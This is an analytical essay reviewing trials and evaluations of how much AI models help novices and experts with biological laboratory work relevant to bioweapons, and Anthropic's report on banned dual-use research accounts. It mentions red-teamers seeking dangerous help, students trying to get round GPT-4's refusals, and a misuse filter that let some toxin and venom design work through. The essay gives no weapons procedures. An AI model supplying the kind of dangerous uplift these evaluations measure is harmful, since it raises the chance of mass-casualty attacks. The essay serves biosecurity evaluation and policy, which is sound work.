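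The AI group did better on most other measures. On average, they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of AI users succeeded at this task, against 63 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. That is a fair reading, though the evidence for a modest benefit relies on the pooled analysis, which they added after seeing how few people had finished.

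The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, though there were too few of them to be sure that they were worse forecasters than the rest. Still, the specialists greatly overestimated novices, which is a warning to developers who rely on such opinions.

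The trial only slightly changed forecasters' views of the overall danger. Before seeing the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards, the median was 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

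### Wrong advice and missing hand skills

The result may have occurred because the novices lacked manual skills that no chatbot could supply. Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggested that a demonstration may teach some techniques better than text does. Over the eight weeks, AI users also lost confidence in the models' usefulness, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. But more than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive for several generations, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor.

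*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the AI group more closely by reading participants' conversations with the models alongside their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task because it starts with a choice of materials and method. A person can make that choice entirely at a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful there.

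Sixty people in the trial asked for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The request records therefore made choosing materials look easier than it was, and made it look as though the other 44 had failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on what each person used in their last attempt.

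| People in the AI group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not separated | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

About half of the people who started the task had therefore made a mistake that even perfect lab technique could not have fixed. The models had often given them wrong advice. If all 60 had made the right choices and then done as well at the bench as the 29 did, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 per cent) would have finished, compared with 18 per cent of the internet-only group. The trial would then have shown considerable uplift on this task.

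That figure is probably too high. The 29 who chose well may also have been more careful or able, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. Seventeen of the 29 still failed, and missing hand skills could explain many of those failures. The recount also covers only one of the three core tasks, and even more people failed at producing the virus than at assembling the DNA.

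So the trial no longer supports the claim that AI made no difference mainly because the novices lacked hand skills. It is still compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners fail to recognise wrong answers. A trained biologist would probably have questioned some of the advice these novices followed. The novices lacked judgment at least as much as dexterity, and they would need less judgment to use a model that gives correct advice.

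Newer models seem to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models had handled poorly written questions much less well. This matters especially for novices, who are the most likely to ask such questions. Before the reanalysis appeared, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7 per cent of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial. The reanalysis suggests that this may be too low, but only another trial can show how many novices would turn better advice into a finished product.

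Mak also co-wrote Jia and colleagues' article on tacit knowledge, published nine days earlier, so the reanalysis supports a position SecureBio already held. However, the recount relies on participants' notebook records, which are stronger evidence than an opinion about how long a technique takes to learn.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller test, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked with biological materials at a bench, and randomly chose five to use ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. Participants had to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took about three days, and each person could try twice.

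On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If the same four people would have finished with or without AI, at least three of them would land in the AI group by chance about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed proinsulin in samples from only three people with AI and two without. The results are consistent with AI helping, as the paper concludes, but they could also be due to chance.

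Unlike a lone attacker, participants who got stuck were offered guidance by a specialist, such as help with writing another prompt. This let the researchers see how people handled the later stages, which they would otherwise have missed, but it also gave both groups access to an expert tutor. The researchers acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, since people without AI could mostly complete it.

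The researchers' observations of the volunteers were more informative than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1, although volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down. As in the Active Site trial, some of what looked like beginners' trouble with equipment came from the model's advice.

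### Biology questions at a computer

A study by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others found a much larger effect, but it involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Many were multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and faults, and others involved programming. Ten people without STEM backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did the rest.

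The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so novices with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. Those with AI also outscored specialists who worked without it.

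The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better AI cannot explain the difference between the two results. A likelier explanation is that an expert had already done part of the novice's work by writing each question, identifying the problem and, in the multiple-choice tests, listing possible answers. At the bench, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful reply. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about using tests with expert-written questions to predict what novices can do.

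One result from the computer-based study also suggests that much of the models' value lay in locating and explaining literature. On the longest problem, people without AI scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent, which was not a meaningful difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for the AI to find. This result is only a hint, because the test had flaws, including a missing section in the instructions to participants.

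The headline result depends on fewer people than a reader might assume from the total of 57. The same ten people answered six of the eight sets, alternating between using AI and working without it. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between the groups, but ten people still can't represent novices in general.

The ten also failed to get the best out of the models. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25 per cent with AI, while the best model scored 49 per cent alone, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible when the model is usually right, but the Active Site novices who followed wrong advice show the risk when it is not.

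### Three definitions of a novice

| | Active Site trial | Los Alamos pilot | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "novice" | No more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques | No previous work in a biology laboratory | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account |
| People and recruitment | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, through local advertisements | Ten employees of a national laboratory | Ten people without STEM backgrounds and 47 with them; most of the ten were staff |
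| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | About three days, with a second attempt allowed | From 1.5 to 13 hours for each problem |
| Equipment | A fully equipped laboratory, with materials | A standard laboratory, with materials | A computer |
| Incentives | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Not stated | For most of the ten, hourly pay with no reward for performance; not stated for the 47 |
| Skill with AI | Four hours' training; use varied widely | No training described; specialists helped with prompts | Some had experience of testing or prompting models |

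None of these groups matches the "STEM graduate" of the safety frameworks. Only about one in seven of the Active Site participants had a bachelor's degree or higher, so they were mostly STEM students. The ten people without STEM backgrounds in the computer-based study included a computer science student and a psychology student concentrating on neuroscience. Los Alamos did not report what its employees had studied, but national laboratory employees are unlikely to be typical of people who have never used a pipette.

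The participants in the largest trial were also better at reasoning than most people. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale where the general average is 100 and about one person in six scores above 115. The low success rates are therefore more reassuring about ordinary people, who would probably have done worse, than about an attacker as able as these students and with more time.

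Differences in incentives and in skill with AI make the studies even harder to compare. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, good incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on how people perform. Someone paid by the hour with no bonus has little reason to spend another evening on a problem. In the Active Site trial, some people hardly used the AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed it an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong. Luca Righetti, who wrote the risk model and was a senior author of the trial, wrote for the evaluation organisation METR that trials may understate what AI can do because participants are slow to learn how to use it. This is plausible, but the trial doesn't directly support it, since people who used the models more, or showed them more images, were not significantly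 more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Attackers whom recruitment leaves out

Participants in these trials often don't closely resemble the attackers they are meant to represent. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were meant, at least in part, to assess the worst that an attacker could do. Yet most of the 16 studies recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. One interviewee also complained that people confuse two questions: how well people use AI for a task now, which a trial measures, and how well they will use the same model after a few years' practice, which a safety decision often depends on.

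The trials were harder than an attack in one way, because researchers set the goals. Participants who struggled to assemble DNA could not switch to a plan that avoided it, whereas real attackers can choose their task, as the Rajneeshees did when they picked an easy organism. In other ways the trials were easier. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which al-Qaeda's biologists spent much of their time trying to arrange, and split the work into simplified tasks. It is unclear which of these differences matters more, so the 5 or 6 per cent who finished could be too high or too low as an estimate for real attackers.

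Some attackers persist for a year or more. The 156 hours in the Active Site trial are about four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study in the evenings. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed for a year, which is about 13 times as long. More time would help people with and without AI, so it could either shrink or widen the gap between them. If AI mainly speeds up learning, as it may have done with growing cells, a lead of six days matters little to someone who has a year. But the gap could keep growing if AI gets people past an obstacle that would otherwise make them give up.

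The Los Alamos paper suggests a rule for representing persistent attackers in a short trial. The number of people using AI should be about 1 divided by the chance that the attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means 100 people. A group of 100 is meant to catch successes that happen about once in 100 attempts, and it would include at least one such success about 63 per cent of the time. But 100 beginners trying once each are not equivalent to one person trying 100 times, who learns from each failure or may have a weakness that makes every attempt fail in the same way.

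A real novice can also pay for help. Active Site blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them. This was the right choice for isolating the effect of AI, but it excludes somebody who hires a tutor or a technician, or who has advisers online like the man arrested in Cologne. That person would be more capable than the trial's novices but might gain less from AI, since human advisers already give some of the same help.

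Groups are missing too. Each Active Site participant had to complete all three core tasks alone, whereas a group needs only one member who can do each. The trial's results allow a rough estimate of the difference. In the internet-only group, 14 of the 76 people assembled the DNA, nine produced the virus and five did both. Everyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at growing cells. Suppose that three people like these worked together, and that each performed as they had alone. The chance that the three would have both skills between them is

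1 − (62/76)³ − (67/76)³ + (58/76)³ ≈ 22 per cent.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody could assemble the DNA and that nobody could produce the virus. The last term adds back the groups that could do neither, which were subtracted twice. A single person's chance was 6.6 per cent, so going from one novice to three would more than triple the success rate without any AI. That increase is larger than any effect of AI within the trial's confidence interval. However, a lone novice would have to find two willing people, and real groups might do worse because of quarrels and secrecy, or better because members teach one another.

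### Why an average can miss a rare success

Active Site estimates that AI multiplied success by between 0.69 and 2.4 for "the average novice". An attack needs only one person to succeed, and that person may be far from average.

Suppose that one novice in 200 is unusually gifted at laboratory work. This novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing a difficult procedure without AI and a 50 per cent chance with it. The other 199 always fail, with or without AI. AI then raises the average success rate from 0.025 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which is too small a change for a trial of this size to detect. A group of 77 AI users would contain no gifted novice about 68 per cent of the time (0.995⁷⁷), and the researchers would very probably report that nobody had succeeded in either group.

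At the same rates, about 100,000 of the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's model would be gifted. The AI system would raise the number able to complete the procedure from 5,000 to 50,000, even though it does nothing for 99.5 per cent of novices.

The example is invented, but the Active Site results suggest that ability was concentrated in a few people. Across both groups, 26 people assembled the DNA and 23 produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about four people would have managed both, but nine did. Part of the excess comes from people who left early and so failed at everything, but the rest suggests that some novices were much better than others. Five of the nine had no AI and went from almost no laboratory experience to completing the core tasks in eight weeks, using only the internet for guidance. In the trial of Beam, one participant also far outscored the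 rest.

Hong and colleagues compared participants by reasoning ability, laboratory experience and previous use of AI, and found no clear difference in how much AI helped them. The comparison covered only growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. It could have revealed a steady trend, such as larger gains for better reasoners, but not a large gain for one person in 200.

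A bigger trial would help, but it would have to be very large. The AI group would need about 600 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of the gifted novices in the example, and one success among 600 would be weak evidence. It would be more efficient to screen a large number of beginners with a short practical test and invite only the best into the laboratory, where half would work with AI and half without. Righetti told METR's readers that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and that skilled staff were harder to find than money, so a screened trial seems affordable. Its success rate would apply only to strong novices. To estimate the rate for the whole population, an analyst would have to multiply it by the share of people who passed the screening test and add an estimate for everyone who did not.

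## Tests that use experts as participants or as the standard

The laboratory trials with novices do not show how much AI helps people who already know biology. Trained biologists take part in many tests of AI systems, in different roles. Some are participants, who attempt a task with or without AI so that researchers can measure their uplift. Others serve as the standard, answering questions without AI so that researchers can compare a model's score with theirs. Others are red-teamers, who play the part of an attacker, try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it was. The claim that a model "beats experts" comes from comparing its score with theirs, which does not measure what an expert could do with the model.

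### Two studies from early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 100 participants. Fifty were "experts" with a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were "students" who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

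On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI also pointed out that conventional significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. The result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect.

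The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their training or because their model refused less. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

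RAND tested teams instead of individuals. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe 15 teams of three people, each of which had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Twelve were standard teams, for which RAND suggested a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. In each scenario, one standard team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. The members were both experimental participants and red-teamers playing attackers.

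Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. RAND combined the scores like this:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Taking the square root of the product penalises a plan with uneven scores. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given 2.88.

The standard teams averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without one (P = 0.64). With only 12 teams, RAND's figures are compatible with a chatbot effect anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The study is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not greatly improve such teams' planning, but it can't exclude a modest benefit.

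RAND added three teams with different backgrounds to the third scenario. The table shows all six teams that worked on it.

| Team | Background | Resources | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mixed | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Standard | Mixed | Internet and chatbot A | 2.37 |
| Standard | Mixed | Internet and chatbot B | 3.24 |
| "Crimson" | Operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or language models | Internet and chatbot A | 2.12 |
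| "Crimson" | As above | Internet and chatbot B | 1.25 |
| "Black" | Highly experienced with language models, but not in biology or operations | Internet and chatbot B | 5.24 |

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The black team produced the highest-scoring plan of all 15, but its skill with chatbots does not seem to explain this, because its members did well on biology mainly by reading the academic literature carefully. Only four specialists scored the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by about half a point on average. The plan would still have been the best in its scenario with half a point taken off, though a result from one team is weak evidence.

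Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were more useful for shaping future research than as definitive findings. Both tested models from 2023, so their results are now out of date. Their lessons about study design have lasted better. Refusals can hide information a model could otherwise provide, and differences between participants can obscure the model's effect.

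### Virologists tested in their own specialties

The most widely quoted comparison with experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. Its questions concern problems that come up in virology laboratories, and many include images. According to Anthropic, the human baseline comes from scientists answering questions within their own specialty. This makes the comparison much fairer, because virology is a broad field and a model could easily beat specialists on a family of viruses they have never worked with.

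According to Zhang and colleagues, who used the VCT in their study of novices, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question, which they had not seen before, and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the task is to pick out all the true ones.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that in 2025 the leading model scored 43.8 per cent and the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. The same model "outperformed 94% of expert virologists". That percentage is the share of the virologists tested who did worse than the model, even in their own areas, not the share of questions the model answered correctly.

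The virologists' low average partly results from the test's format. Suppose each question has seven statements and one mistake loses the whole mark. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently, will get 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the questions right. Someone who is correct 89 per cent of the time will get about 44 per cent. A fairly small difference in knowledge can therefore double the score, so the model's lead, though real, does not mean it has twice the virologists' expertise.

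Newer models have moved further ahead of the expert baseline. In September 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 58 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored about 57 per cent in April, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card. All four scores are more than double the baseline, so passing it no longer helps distinguish leading models.

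### AI agents against specialists

Some newer tests let a model work as an agent that can use software and revise its work, instead of only answering questions. Chan and colleagues report that on one set of these tests, ABC-Bench, every agent tested beat the median human expert at three kinds of biological design and laboratory automation task. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot successfully carried out instructions that one of the models had written. This is stronger evidence than a quiz score because the instructions worked in a physical laboratory. But an agent can beat the median expert and still do worse than many of the experts.

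Anthropic uses a harder comparison from the company Dyno Therapeutics, in which people or models analyse unfamiliar genetic sequences and design better ones. Since 2018, 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology have taken the test. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 75th percentile on design and their 90th on prediction, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the top human score. Using the best of eight attempts gives the model an advantage if each person had only one. The experts here are specialists in data analysis, who may never have grown a virus. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator of design ability, "necessary but insufficient".

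### What beating experts on questions leaves open

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. This does not show that AI makes a novice an expert, because the novices had far more time than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes. The tests also left out much of what an expert does in a laboratory, such as noticing when advice is wrong.

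Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that a novice could get much less from the model than an expert could. The model's errors included figures wrong by a factor of ten and misreadings of published findings. Users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Scientifically trained fellows at the company, who took part for the first time, said they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers.

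An expert can gain from a model that scores below experts. Suppose a virologist answers 22 per cent of a set of questions correctly, a weaker model answers 20 per cent correctly, and their successes are independent. At least one of them will be right on 1 − (0.78 × 0.80), or about 38 per cent, of the questions. A virologist who could always tell which answer was right would therefore score about 38 per cent with the model's help. Real experts can't always tell, so their gain would be smaller. The gain depends on how well people and models complement each other, which a comparison of their separate scores does not measure.

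### Trials with trained biologists in 2026

Anthropic has run most of the recent tests with expert participants. The trial for Claude Opus 4.6, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, continued with Mythos Preview in April. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 27 per cent of the available marks in the control group to 68 per cent in the best-scoring group, which used Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. This is a much larger difference than either study found in 2024. But 4.3 is still more than twice Anthropic's warning level of 1.8 for Opus 4.6.

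Later exercises involved defensive or otherwise beneficial research. In September, Anthropic repeated its crop disease exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The two teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher than the three without one, the reverse of the June result with Mythos 5. However, graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but, as in June, no team worked without it for comparison.

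Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a larger exercise with the version Anthropic released in November. Participants had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best report came from a team with an expert in the field. Saving an expert two or three weeks is a real gain, but worth much less if the plan would fail. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for new weapons but complained that nobody knew what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

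Anthropic's decisions also rely heavily on red-teamers' ratings. For Mythos 5.1, experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Red-teamers can explore attacks that no standard test includes, but they have to guess how much an attacker would have managed without the model, and the chemists' scores show how far such guesses can differ. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based most of its decision on weaknesses that expert and non-expert red-teamers had found in the model's judgment, ideas and technical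 advice.

No published trial appears to compare trained biologists with and without AI on laboratory work. The largest randomised laboratory trial tested the people least able to spot a model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who edited genes successfully with help from an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. This shows that the system's advice can work, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of them would have succeeded anyway.

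### The case for testing experts first

Some people who work on AI and biosecurity think tests should look at experts before novices. They argue that experts will benefit from a new capability first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. If developers wait until a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers had advanced training, including Aum Shinrikyo's virologist and, if the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins.

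The usual reply is that there are far more non-experts than experts. A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a trained biologist lacks one necessary step for a task, a STEM graduate lacks ten, and neither can succeed without AI. A model supplies each missing step with probability *q*, independently of the others. The biologist succeeds with probability *q* and the graduate with probability *q*¹⁰. The last column assumes that both groups are equally likely to try, and uses the ratio from Righetti's model of about 133 STEM graduates to each laboratory biologist with a doctorate.

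| Chance that the model supplies a missing step | Biologist succeeds | Graduate succeeds | Successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | About 4 biologists for each graduate |
| 70% | 70% | 3% | About 5 graduates for each biologist |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | About 50 graduates for each biologist |

With a weak model, most of the danger comes from biologists, and a novice trial would find almost nothing. As the model improves, graduates become the larger source of danger because there are more of them. The invented figures make this shift look neater than it would be, but they support using expert trials as an early warning and novice trials to judge how widely the danger has spread.

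The warning works only if experts and novices attempt the same task. Developers' thresholds usually pair experts with novel threats, which are harder. OpenAI predicted in 2024 that models would speed up the search for information on existing threats before they could help create new ones. Anthropic's decisions on Mythos 5.1 fit that prediction, since the company treats the model as past its threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for new ones. A developer that tests experts only on novel threats could therefore see a model cross the novice threshold before the expert one. To get an early warning, the developer would have to measure how much models help experts with known threats, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds for serious risk don't cover.

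Another objection is that AI adds little for experts because they already have much of the knowledge. This is probably right for specialists working on their own subject. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with problems, while scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The objection is weaker for biologists in general. The control group in the Mythos Preview trial earned only about a quarter of the marks, which left plenty of room for improvement. Because gains can differ so much, Chan and colleagues want developers to report uplift separately for each kind of user. Anthropic could not do this for Claude Sonnet 5 because it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

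Expert trials are also harder to run well, because experts differ so much that a comparison between two small groups may mostly reflect which experts were assigned to each. One remedy is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. If experts' scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and one person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, two separate groups of 25 would measure the effect of AI with a standard error of 0.57 points. Having the same 50 people do both tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.22, small enough to detect a gain like the 0.88 points that OpenAI's experts showed. However, people who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task.

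The most serious objection to expert trials is that they may give dangerous information to the people best able to use it. OpenAI required background checks and confidentiality agreements, watched the experts in person and took away their phones. It also limited the number of participants, since every repeat would expose another group. Each of its five tasks involved a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete plan. This sensible precaution meant the study could not measure whether anyone could produce such a plan. Anthropic's crop disease exercise avoids some of this danger because its task is defensive, and a laboratory trial could use a harmless virus, as Active Site did with novices. Researchers would then have to judge how far skill at the harmless task carries over to a dangerous one.

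## What records of real AI use show

Trials measure what people can do with AI when a researcher sets the task, so they can't show who outside a trial wants that kind of help. AI companies have some evidence on this because they can see how people use their models, but they had published almost nothing about biology before 10 September 2026, when Anthropic released *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of this misuse was hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but five cases concern biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

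### Five cases involving working scientists

The users in all five cases were working research scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic was concerned because their research was dual-use, meaning that the same results could help develop a medicine or a weapon. It banned their accounts but withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

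| Subject | User | Institution | Help from Claude | Anthropic's estimate of uplift | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A researcher on a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists | Work planned at a military research institute | Later, editing of research outputs | None given | Blocked the grant application |
| Bird flu | A researcher who exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | A credible research setting | Study design, data analysis, interpretation and editing | Limited, mainly "clerical assistance" | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
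| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | One customer of a reseller | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | None given | Let the work through |
| Venoms | A researcher seeking new painkillers and other drugs | A state-supported research programme | Cataloguing and computer-based design | None given | Let most of the work through |
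| Toxins | A researcher redesigning several toxins by computer | A national research programme | Design work and quarterly progress reports | None given | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic estimated uplift only for the bird flu researcher, and its description is a little odd, because planning a study and deciding which experiments matter most are not clerical tasks. Anthropic may have meant that the older models did them superficially, which would fit its view that those models could not do expert biology. The estimate is a judgment made from reading conversations, with no baseline for how far the researcher would have got with a search engine, a colleague or another company's model.

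None of the five users resembles a novice. They are closer to the stronger attacker Anthropic assumes, a well-resourced team, but they don't match that well either. They mostly used Claude to do familiar work faster, such as drafting a proposal or analysing data, rather than to replace a missing specialist.

Anthropic also raises the possibility that the user does not know what the research is for, which the usual archetypes leave out. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The archetypes normally assume that one person has both the skill and the intent. In a state programme, the intent may belong to an official who never uses the model, so a developer could question the scientist, get honest answers and learn nothing about the danger.

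### Research that passed the filter by design

Anthropic's filter barely interfered with the venom and toxin projects, and the company wrote that this was "by design." It had built the filter around an assumed attacker, a novice seeking information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The two researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds, so neither their expertise nor their work matched what the filter was built to catch.

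The venom project had an explicit medical aim, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary drug research, so these cases don't show that the filter failed. Anthropic does not claim that anything dangerous came of either project. But the cases do show that a count of blocked requests is no guide to how experts use a model, since it would leave out most of what these two users did.

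Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot work in such areas and that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for vetted users. The conclusion is reasonable, though it also supports a policy the company had already adopted. These cases suggest that vetting would work mainly by checking institutions. All five users seem to have been what they appeared to be and would probably have passed a check of their qualifications, but Anthropic was worried about where they worked and who paid for the research.

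None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The broad restrictions on those models may be the reason. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so the record covers only about three months of their use. It also includes only misuse that somebody noticed.

### Weapons developers or ordinary virologists

Two former US officials who reviewed the findings before publication described them in more alarming terms than Anthropic did. Volz's *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, once the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention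 in 2025, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Weber and Monarez both claimed more than the evidence supports, unless they saw material that Anthropic withheld. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz when discussing the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." But Klein was concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

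Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more sceptical in an interview with Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026). Koblentz pointed out that the pathogens in question already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military link is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active programme. Anthropic published almost none of this, partly to protect the scientists.

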